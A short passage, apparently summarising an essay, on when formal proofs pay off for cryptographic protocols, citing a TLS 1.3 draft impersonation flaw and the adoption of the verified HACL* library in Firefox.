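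The case for proof is strongest for cryptographic protocols. Their designers have to state the security goals precisely anyway, and the designs change slowly because both ends of a conversation must follow them. A later patch also can't restore the secrecy of messages that an attacker has already read. Proofs can help before there is any code to patch. Researchers verifying a draft of TLS 1.3, the current standard for encrypted web connections, found an attack that let someone impersonate a client. But verified code can be hard to adopt. According to the essay, differences in coding style were an obstacle when Firefox adopted HACL*, a verified cryptography library. A funder who pays for a proof should therefore agree with the maintainers beforehand on how they will use the code and who will update the proof.
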